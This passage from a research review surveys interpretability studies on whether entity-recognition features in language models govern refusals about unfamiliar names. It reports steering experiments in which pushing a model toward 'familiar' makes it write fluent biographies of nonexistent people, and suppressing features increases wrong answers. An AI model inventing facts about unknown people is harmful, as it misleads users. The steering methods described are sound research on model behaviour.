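The single features had effects of 2 to 8 questions out of 41, none clearly different from zero. The average difference had a much larger effect, so the weak results don't mean that familiarity has no influence on refusal. The model probably spreads the relevant information over many features, so the one with the best label misses most of it. This would also fit the high strengths that Lindsey and colleagues needed.

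In Gemma, making an unfamiliar entity look known had more effect on average than the reverse, which is the same asymmetry seen in Claude. Llama showed the opposite, so the imbalance in Claude is not a general property of how language models handle unfamiliar names. Some of the imbalance may also depend on the method, since Che and Li changed only one token position and the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

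Other tests of single features have failed outright. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responded to 88 per cent of their invented entities and to none of the real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model refused. The feature is in layer 22 of 26, so it may come too late to affect the decision.

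Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found an entity-recognition feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. Suppressing 200 features at once had a far larger effect than suppressing 200 random ones. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62 to 77 per cent, and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to zero. The random control showed that the features mattered, but only checking the answers showed that suppressing them made the model invent more.

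### Models with no refusal to switch off

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a stronger effect in both directions by using an average difference to steer Gemma-4-12B on questions about Polish athletes. Pushing the model's state towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing it towards "familiar" reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often ruined the text.

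The push that ended the refusals was about 13 per cent of the length of the internal state, and the push that produced refusals every time was about 39 per cent. Both are far smaller than the push in the Gemma 2 study, though Brzezinka applied them at every token position. Brzezinka says these results show that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's own recognition of a name normally controls it.

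The other three model families in the same study, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never refused. The largest model in each gave 1,600 answers without a refusal, although a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones in all of them. Brzezinka's earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports the same pattern in the Bielik models, which write biographies of invented athletes even though their activations mark the names as unfamiliar. Evidently a model can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones without refusing to answer about the unfamiliar ones. This fits the suggestion by Lindsey and colleagues that the default refusal comes from fine-tuning.

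It also limits what a replication can test in a base model, which has not had such training. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes an experiment that gave the base version of Gemma-2-2B the Batkin sentence and activated all 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. With the features at twice their reference activation, "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent and overtook "golf" as the top answer. At five times, the output broke down. The model was already guessing a sport before the features were activated, although the post presents the result as an induced hallucination. The new answer was also Jordan's sport, so the injected features probably carried facts about him. In Claude, the known-entity and known-answer features let the model guess without supplying the content of the guess.
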